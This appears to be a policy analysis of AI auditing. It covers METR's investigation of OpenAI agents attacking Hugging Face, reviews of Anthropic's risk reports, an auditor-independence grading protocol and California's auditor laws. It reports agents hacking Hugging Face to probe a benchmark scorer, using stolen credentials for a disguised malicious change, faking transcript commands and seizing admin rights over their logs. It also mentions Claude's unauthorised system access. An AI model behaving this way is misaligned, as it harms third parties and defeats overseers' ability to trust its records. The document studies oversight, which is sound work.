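OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement covered the period from 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the package store, to 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later.

Agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but these limits excluded both from the investigation. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations ask whether an incident is part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. The agreement left out all three questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another attack. Customers therefore cannot learn from METR's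 report whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### Three visits, and what the extra records changed

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited the investigators back because they had questions about gaps in the records.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board entries | Share of agents' activity covered |
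|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Just over 90% |

To estimate the last column, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages were about the attack, and METR could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and found that its selection covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the third visit, METR identified the likely author of 99 of the 100 messages. Even with only one miss in the sample, about 5% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the dataset. Some transcripts also have gaps, so METR's estimate of the activity covered is lower.

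The additional transcripts revealed that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case it found was a small and obvious test. The investigators would probably have missed this if OpenAI had not invited them back.

This kind of falsification also defeats the signed logs that Nichols and colleagues recommend. The agents changed the software that carried out their commands, so the software returned a false result and the log recorded it. A signature would have shown only that nobody altered the entry afterwards.

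### Reading the evidence with a model that took part

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. The investigators therefore had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages or deceiving humans. These agents listed relevant entries and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote summaries. The investigators checked selected passages themselves.

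The method was fast but unreliable. METR reports that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The search for falsified commands missed at least one agent that had certainly run them, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

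GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the rest were probably all instances of an unreleased research model. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but it could not rule this out. The reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is the most vulnerable, because lenient or deceptive analysis agents would have reported the same thing even if it were false. An investigator could test the finding by repeating the search with another company's model, or by planting known examples of deception and counting how many the search finds.

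### What OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR could each show

| Party | Evidence it held | What it could not show alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts with the agents' reasoning, the message board, the models and their training records | What the agents did inside Hugging Face's servers, beyond what the transcripts record |
| Hugging Face | Traces of about 17,600 actions on its own systems | Why the agents attacked, or how they organised themselves |
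| METR | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board entries and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | The full damage, and whether OpenAI's other statements were accurate |

The Decoder reports the figure for Hugging Face, which also contacted the FBI. Hugging Face's evidence was valuable because OpenAI did not control it. For example, Hugging Face says it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. METR relied on timelines from both companies for technical details of the intrusion.

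The transcripts were better evidence of why the agents attacked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hiding the solutions would therefore not have removed their main reason for attacking.

OpenAI's own evidence also had a weakness. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. If an outside witness had received the root hash of an append-only log each day, investigators could have detected later changes to messages already logged.

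METR also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI says its own researchers cannot use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not test whether it would behave differently if, for example, its task were solvable.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as METR's account, OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings and that METR's work informed the analysis. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify it, so METR's investigation does not confirm OpenAI's account.

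### Who paid for the investigation

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR could probably have paid for this itself, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that help, METR could not have analysed so many transcripts in six days.

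An investigator that takes no fee can still depend on a company's goodwill. METR writes that it was aware its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors admit to such pressure, and the admission is relevant to how much weight the report deserves, particularly where it praises OpenAI's cooperation.

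### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer does not want. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm is low because Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that remains possible.

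In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their agreement becomes less useful with each more capable model. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

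Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version alone would therefore probably give readers too favourable a view. However, Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, so readers still learned that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker.

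In November, METR published two more documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Secrecy was a more serious problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might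 have reached a different conclusion.

These reviews can influence a company before the public sees the result. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May and issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Preparing records for an outsider can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

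METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes gaps METR found in OpenAI's system.

### Who can publish, redact and end the access

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. The table compares this arrangement with the two earlier ones.

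| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, October review | Anthropic, embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR sees | Records that OpenAI supplies, and conversations with staff | The internal risk report | Internal tools and information |
| Who decides on publication | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | METR, unless Anthropic uses its veto | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | Any part of the review | Certain sensitive findings |
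| How long access lasts | Six days on site | One review | Ongoing |
| Who can end it | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto the embedded team's reports, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that it can still require redactions. Because Anthropic has no veto, METR can publish the conclusion that a model is dangerous. But if Anthropic redacts the evidence, the public has to decide whether to believe METR without seeing its reasons.

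METR's right to describe the redactions is therefore important. For the November assessment, METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR's private report on OpenAI contained over a hundred passages of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI let METR quote only thirty publicly. METR paraphrased some of the others, labelled them as such, and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

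An earlier METR project gave companies more protection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under terms that let a company withdraw silently. This may persuade hesitant companies to take part, but the public might never learn that a company had withdrawn after seeing a bad result.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks independence and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the work.

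Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But these terms do not address friendships, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access still has a reason to avoid a serious dispute. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. If several evaluators examined some of the same questions, people would be more likely to notice if the company lost one critic.

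Companies have good reasons to limit access. A laptop stolen from an evaluator could expose details of model training or of unrepaired security flaws. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several AI companies' secrets is an attractive target.

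### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside investigators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

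The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he maintains that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts do not establish what information the researchers shared or which rule applied to it. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. Either way, other employees may now be less willing to speak to an evaluator without a manager's approval. Such reluctance would have hampered the Hugging Face investigation, in which the nine researchers explained how OpenAI had selected its records. An access agreement could reduce this problem by specifying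 what employees may discuss with evaluators, through which channels, and how the company will protect those who follow these rules.

### Where the investigations stand on the assurance scale

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can justify. The auditor's access should increase with the level, and can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. The access given below for the two highest levels is inferred from what the auditor has to establish.

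| Level | What the auditor can establish | Access needed | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Limited non-public information, much of it supplied by the company | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information about systems and practices | A near-term goal for leading companies |
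| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Enough to check most of the company's claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough to detect hidden or falsified records | Not yet feasible |

Three of the paper's many authors work at METR and two at AIUC, so some organisations whose work the scale could measure helped write it. The paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

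METR's October review belongs at AAL-1 at most. It covered risks across the company, which is typical of a higher level, but its only evidence was a document written by Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues could find weaknesses in the document's argument but could not discover facts it left out.

The Hugging Face investigation also fits AAL-1 best, though parts of it went further. The investigators read the agents' original reasoning, spoke to staff and measured how complete OpenAI's records were, finding that the first selection covered less than a third of the activity. However, OpenAI set the questions and dates, and METR could not search the company's systems itself. METR also had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical step in the incident took place between 26 June and 6 July.

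The November assessment of Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data, and it examined a question about the whole company. But it covered only one type of risk, while Brundage and colleagues want audits to also cover misuse, information security and harm to users. The embedded team could meet AAL-2 more fully if it examined those subjects and could choose its own evidence.

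None of the investigations comes close to AAL-4, which would require METR to rule out significant deception by the company. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not rule out deception by the model that analysed its evidence.

A higher level would make the auditor more confident but would not necessarily help the public, as the redactions in November show. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then check whether the summary was fair without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

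They also propose that an audit's findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. METR's reviews of the August risk report cover Anthropic's models of July 2026, and its separate assessment covers the company's research in October. The manufacturer could not rely on these findings for a later Claude model. The findings also do not cover forged invoices, because METR was assessing catastrophic risk.

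## Grading an auditor's independence: the Ghanem and Al-Bander protocol

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it searched the Hugging Face transcripts with agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Most definitions of an independent auditor don't address this problem because they cover only who employs and pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no judgement with three grades: who controls the auditor, which technology the auditor shares with the system it examines, and who could have altered the evidence. The protocol appeared in September and was revised in November in response to outside comments.

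### Three grades from 0 to 3

The protocol calls the three scales principal (P), substrate (S) and evidence (E) independence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor (P) | Technology shared with the audited agent (S) | Evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, guardrails and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | The provider's logs |
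| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different vendor and tools, and at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI model, separate access to the data, and rule-based programs for key checks | As for grade 2, plus remote attestation of the software |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(P, S, E). Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants undeserved approval needs to defeat only one safeguard. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent hires an outside accountant, who reads signed logs with an AI tool built on the same model as the agent. The grades are P = 2, S = 0 and E = 2, so the audit gets 0. A hidden instruction that worked on the agent could also work on the accountant's tool.

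METR's Hugging Face investigation would probably get 2 for control, 0 or 1 for technology, and 1 for evidence, since OpenAI kept the records.

Existing rules mostly address control. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, covers impartiality but not shared technology or altered evidence. New York City's law on audits of hiring software has the same gap. Research on AI audits often neglects even control. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. About two-thirds of these audits were concepts or proposals, so the review is weak evidence about commercial practice.

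### The seven steps

1. The auditor lists the agent's tools, permissions and memory, and the systems it acts on. If the auditor uses an agent too, it makes the same list for that agent.
2. The auditor maps who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party. This gives P.
3. The auditor compares the models, tools, guardrails and hosting on both sides. This gives S.
4. The auditor collects the records and grades each one. E is the lowest grade among the records on which the opinion depends.
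5. The auditor attacks the agent, for example with prompt injections, from a system that differs from the agent's by at least one grade.
6. A named person decides on the opinion and may refuse to give one. AI systems can gather evidence but cannot issue the opinion.
7. The auditor publishes the opinion with all three grades.

If a vendor will not disclose which model it uses, S cannot exceed 1. Without this cap, a vendor could improve its grade by withholding the information. Vendors will probably object, since some treat it as confidential. The auditor must also record the configuration that was actually running, because a package's name and version don't show whether it loaded correctly. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that silently failed to load most of its rules.

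### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose the agent misses a share *p*_A of faults and the auditor misses a share *p*_B. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a fault is:

*p*_A *p*_B + ρ √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))

If the agent and the auditor each miss 20% of faults, both miss 4% when ρ = 0, 12% when ρ = 0.5 and 20% when ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, the auditor finds none of the faults that the agent missed.

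A related formula gives the number of independent reviewers to which *n* correlated reviewers are equivalent:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers with ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent reviewers. Adding more helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Engineers call the underlying problem common-cause failure. Two backup pumps are a poor safeguard if both depend on the same power supply. The protocol uses the engineers' beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that also affect the other components. The safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of different designs.

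*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) tested this with groups of three AI agents that decided by a two-thirds vote. The groups failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks when their shared tools worked and on 97.8% when those tools had a fault. A fault in what all three agents observed raised the failure rate to 99.6%. The researchers introduced these faults deliberately, so the figures measure how much damage a shared fault does, but not how often one occurs.

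### An internal audit that finds 5.9% of faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the protocol to an imaginary procurement agent, which compares purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts and flags any mismatch. They consider four faults:

- A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that stops the agent from flagging a mismatch.
- A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with altered payee details.
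- An operator edits the agent's log afterwards.
- The agent and the auditor's agent secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

In what Ghanem and Al-Bander describe as a conventional internal audit, the company's audit team runs a second agent on the same model and tools, and that agent reads the provider's logs. Its grades are (1, 0, 1). According to their model, this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults in the first two classes and none in the other two.

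The 5.9% comes from three assumptions. Each agent misses 10% of faults, β is 0.90 for agents on the same model, and the internal team has a 0.6 probability of reporting a fault that its agent has found. If 1,000 faults occur, the first agent misses 100. The second agent also misses 90 of these and catches about 9.9 of the other ten, which is 9.9% of the 100. Multiplying by the 0.6 probability of reporting gives 5.9%.

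This rate comes from values Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from a real audit, and they warn readers not to treat the results as expected detection rates. The rate ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as β varies from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so a team that checked a sample of invoices by hand would probably do better.

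The zeros do not depend on these values, but they do depend on the separate assumption that an auditor without tamper-evident records cannot detect an edited log or secret cooperation. In practice, an auditor might notice a clumsy edit by comparing the log with a bank statement.

The table gives the model's results for several types of audit.

| Audit | Grades (P, S, E) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Edited log | Secret cooperation |
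|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | (1, 0, 1) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model, witnessed logs | (2, 0, 2) | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested logs | (1, 3, 3) | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, attested logs | (2, 3, 3) | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | (3, 3, 1) | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

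In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team with different technology does much better than an external firm that uses the same AI model as the agent. If that is right, a manufacturer that asks its auditor only about fees and ownership misses the more important question of what technology the auditor uses. But the internal team's advantage comes from the chosen β values, which fall from 0.90 at S = 0 to 0.05 at S = 3.

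The lowest value, 0.05, is particularly optimistic. It is based on an auditor that combines models from several vendors with a rule-based program that checks each invoice against its order and receipt. The program can catch the duplicate invoice, but it cannot detect a hidden instruction or secret cooperation. If the models from several vendors are no better at detecting those two faults than a single model from another vendor, the external firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8%.

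### Whether AI reviewers make the same mistakes

The best evidence on shared errors is Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine language models from seven companies answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

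The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected by chance. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. An auditor should therefore not treat agreement among several AI reviewers as near-certainty.

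Kohli's results also cast doubt on the protocol's grades for shared technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander round the panel to two votes, which implies a correlation of 0.44, and use this to set β at 0.46 for a model from a different vendor (S = 2). But 0.44 is also the correlation Kohli measured between models from the same company. Models from different companies averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

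If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, a correlation of 0.44 means the auditor catches about 51% of the faults the agent missed, and a correlation of 0.39 raises this to 55%. The protocol's model assumes a much larger improvement, from 29% to 51%, when the auditor switches from another version of the agent's model to another vendor's model. Changing vendors may therefore improve detection less than the grades suggest.

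This comparison has limits. Kohli included only two pairs of models from the same company, and each pair consisted of different models without shared tools. Two copies of one model with the same instructions and tools could be far more correlated. The tasks were also short classification questions rather than audits, and newer models may behave differently.

Other research supports the general concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and specialised decision models make correlated errors. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a different type of AI tool will make different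 mistakes.

People also tend to miss the same hard cases. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the questions, while the nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison may favour people, because the same annotators' majority view defined the correct answers. Still, it suggests that adding a human reviewer to a panel of models helps more than adding another model, as long as the person examines the evidence instead of approving the models' summary.

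### Whether the lowest grade should decide

The weakest-link rule works well when one safeguard is missing altogether. In the model, the regulator's auditor reads only the provider's logs and finds nothing if the operator edits them, however independent the auditor is otherwise. Averaging that auditor's grades (3, 3, 1) would hide the weakness.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several scoring rules across all 64 combinations of grades. They compared each rule's score, on a common scale, with the detection rate for the fault the audit was worst at finding. An average overstated the audit's strength in 92.2% of combinations, while the minimum did so in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6%, but understated it more often than the minimum. They keep the minimum partly because it is easy to understand and identifies the weakest point.

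A deeper problem with the rule is that the three scales have no common unit. Nobody has shown that a 2 for control is worth as much as a 2 for technology. For high-risk systems, the protocol provisionally requires grades of at least (2, 2, 2). An audit with exactly those grades finds 45.8% of the hardest faults in the model. The internal team with different technology and attested logs finds 51.6%, but it fails the requirement because its control grade is 1. Audits with an overall grade of 1 find between 0% and 51.6%.

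A buyer should therefore read all three grades, and a regulator should not yet use the overall grade as a pass mark. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and describe their minimum requirements as placeholders until someone measures detection in real audits.

### Measuring shared failures

To measure how often an agent and its auditor fail together, researchers need to know which faults were present. They could plant known faults in an agent's work, let several auditors examine it and record which faults each one missed.

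*CascadeLedger* (2026) applied a good design for such a test to a program that checks records of AI systems. The researchers froze the program's code before an independent generator created the faults, so they could not tune the program to the test. It caught at least 99.6% of the faults in each of five families and raised no false alarms on clean records. Many of the faults were mechanical, such as altered fields. A test for auditors of the invoice agent would also have to include forged invoices and hidden instructions.

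The test should use groups of at least three reviewers. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the protocol's calculations, showed that data on pairs can fit two very different explanations. One is that reviewers who use similar technology all miss certain faults. The other is that some faults are merely harder to find, and each additional reviewer has a chance of finding them.

| Reviewers | Faults that all of them miss, if some defeat everyone | Faults that all of them miss, if difficulty varies |
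|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If the first explanation is right, paying for more than two similar reviewers is almost pointless, but if the second is right, a larger panel is useful. The November revision therefore treats the protocol's estimate of 4.6% as an upper limit on the share of faults that no panel of this kind can find.

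In a live audit, nobody knows how many faults exist. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes how to find every combination of accuracy and correlation that is consistent with the judges' answers. For example, two reviewers who disagree about 30% of invoices cannot both be right about 90% of them. The method can expose an implausible claim, but it cannot replace a test with planted faults because the range of correlations it gives may be wide.

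### Genuine records that are incomplete

An evidence grade shows who could have altered a record but doesn't measure how complete the record is. Suppose the manufacturer received 800 invoices in March, but the accounting connector returns at most 500 at a time. The auditor gets a signed, witnessed and attested record of 500 invoices. That record qualifies for E = 3, yet the auditor will miss a duplicate among the other 300. A rule-based checker from another company would miss it too if it used the same connector.

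The revised protocol has a formal rule for this. Every record *r* that supports the opinion gets an evidence grade, *e*(*r*), and a separate label for its scope, σ(*r*). The label is "declared" if the record states three things:

- whether the observation finished
- which population it was meant to cover
- what it left out, and why

Otherwise the label is "undeclared", and the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. The label does not change E, but the report must give the share of supporting records that have a declared scope. In the example, the auditor could not give an opinion on all of March's invoices without the missing 300.

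A declaration can be false or mistaken, so the auditor still has to check it against a second source, as it would a gateway's log. The rule makes this easier because the record must include the number of invoices that should exist.

The protocol also asks auditors to publish their false alarm rate next to their detection rate when they have measured both. Otherwise, an auditor could get a perfect detection rate by flagging every invoice. Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure, tested its own checker on 60 clean cases and had no false alarms. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Certisyn also graded its own systems at 2 for control and 2 for evidence, but acknowledged that these grades are only self-review.

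Even an independent auditor with complete records can use a faulty test. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audits of AI safety benchmarks and found five ways in which technical details that readers can't see can produce a false conclusion. None of their results, which covered only two models and five benchmarks, passed all six checks that they recommend. The three independence grades would not have revealed any of these errors.

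### AI agents as financial auditors

Accounting firms have begun to test agents on entire audits. In 2026 KPMG used more than 100 agents to examine a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, alongside a conventional audit. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work and drafted findings. Staff set the agents' objectives and reviewed the results.

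KPMG's head of UK audit said that the agents went deeper than its accountants in several areas and asked "better questions". An auditor had to step in when one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. According to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, KPMG did not use the trial to sign off the accounts and plans to extend it to as many as 20 larger audits. PwC has run similar tests. KPMG has not published a count of the errors that its agents and accountants both missed, the most important figure for the protocol.

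In *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026) draw lessons from using AI agents at the Swiss Federal Audit Office and argue that public audit offices can no longer treat AI as a distant concern.

The profession's guidance has started to address the risks. In October, the AICPA told financial auditors that AI can distort evidence and their judgement unless firms strengthen supervision and controls (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Britain's Financial Reporting Council says auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying what their AI tools produce. It also warns that a firm could compromise its independence by using insights from those tools to advise the companies it audits. But its 2025 review of the six largest UK firms found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

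The protocol applies the same grades to these audits. If KPMG's agents audited invoices that an agent from the same model family had processed, S would be 0. This overlap will become more common as companies hand their bookkeeping to agents, because most agents depend on a few model families. An audit firm could reduce the risk by asking each client which model it uses, choosing a different one for the audit, and using a rule-based program to match invoices, orders and receipts. The firm's accountants could also examine a random sample of transactions before seeing the agents' conclusions.

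## Governments that license auditors: California's 2026 laws and the alternatives

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol is voluntary, so an auditor that would get a grade of 0 under it can still sell its services. A government can set conditions for auditors and remove auditors that break them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws of this kind on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies it recognises as competent to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

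SB 813 sets a test for auditors but lets them work without passing it, while AB 1405 requires auditors to register before doing certain work but does not test them before they register. Neither law therefore creates a full licence, under which the state would test applicants and bar everyone who failed.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor obtains | Designation as an IVO | A registration number |
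| Does the state judge competence first? | Yes | No, the auditor files information about itself |
| Does an auditor need it to work? | No | Yes, for "covered" audits from 1 January 2029 |
| Deadline for the state | Criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| How the state can withdraw it | Suspension or termination | Removal from the registry |

### How an organisation becomes an IVO

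California's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation and the procedures for ending a designation. The deadline applies only to writing these rules, so the first IVO could be designated later, contrary to Stan's (2026) claim in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the state must certify IVOs by that date.

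An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may not depend on an assessed company for its operations or management. It may accept payment from that company at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the assessment's result.

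The vendor of the invoice agent could therefore pay an IVO $80,000 for an assessment but could not promise a bonus for a pass. It could still hire a more lenient IVO the following year, so IVOs face the same pressure as SOC 2 accountants.

SB 813 leaves the technical standards open. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, then report their findings to the legislature. Where practicable, it should follow existing audit standards and let companies reuse reports they prepared for similar requirements.

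Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's methods and describes changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted report for five years. The report does not have to include audit results, so the public may not learn which agents failed.

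The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO must cover departures from standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. SB 813 does not specify what happens to the IVO's earlier assessments. Browser makers had to decide what to do about existing certificates when they stopped trusting Symantec and Entrust, and California will need to make a similar decision if a terminated IVO has approved agents that companies still use.

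### What a registered auditor must do

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors applying to the registry to give the agency their contact details, their certifications, the California laws they audit against and a description of their procedures, including the basis for any claim that the procedures are accurate. The law doesn't require an exam or list grounds for refusing an applicant, but the agency could make the registry stricter by adopting additional professional standards.

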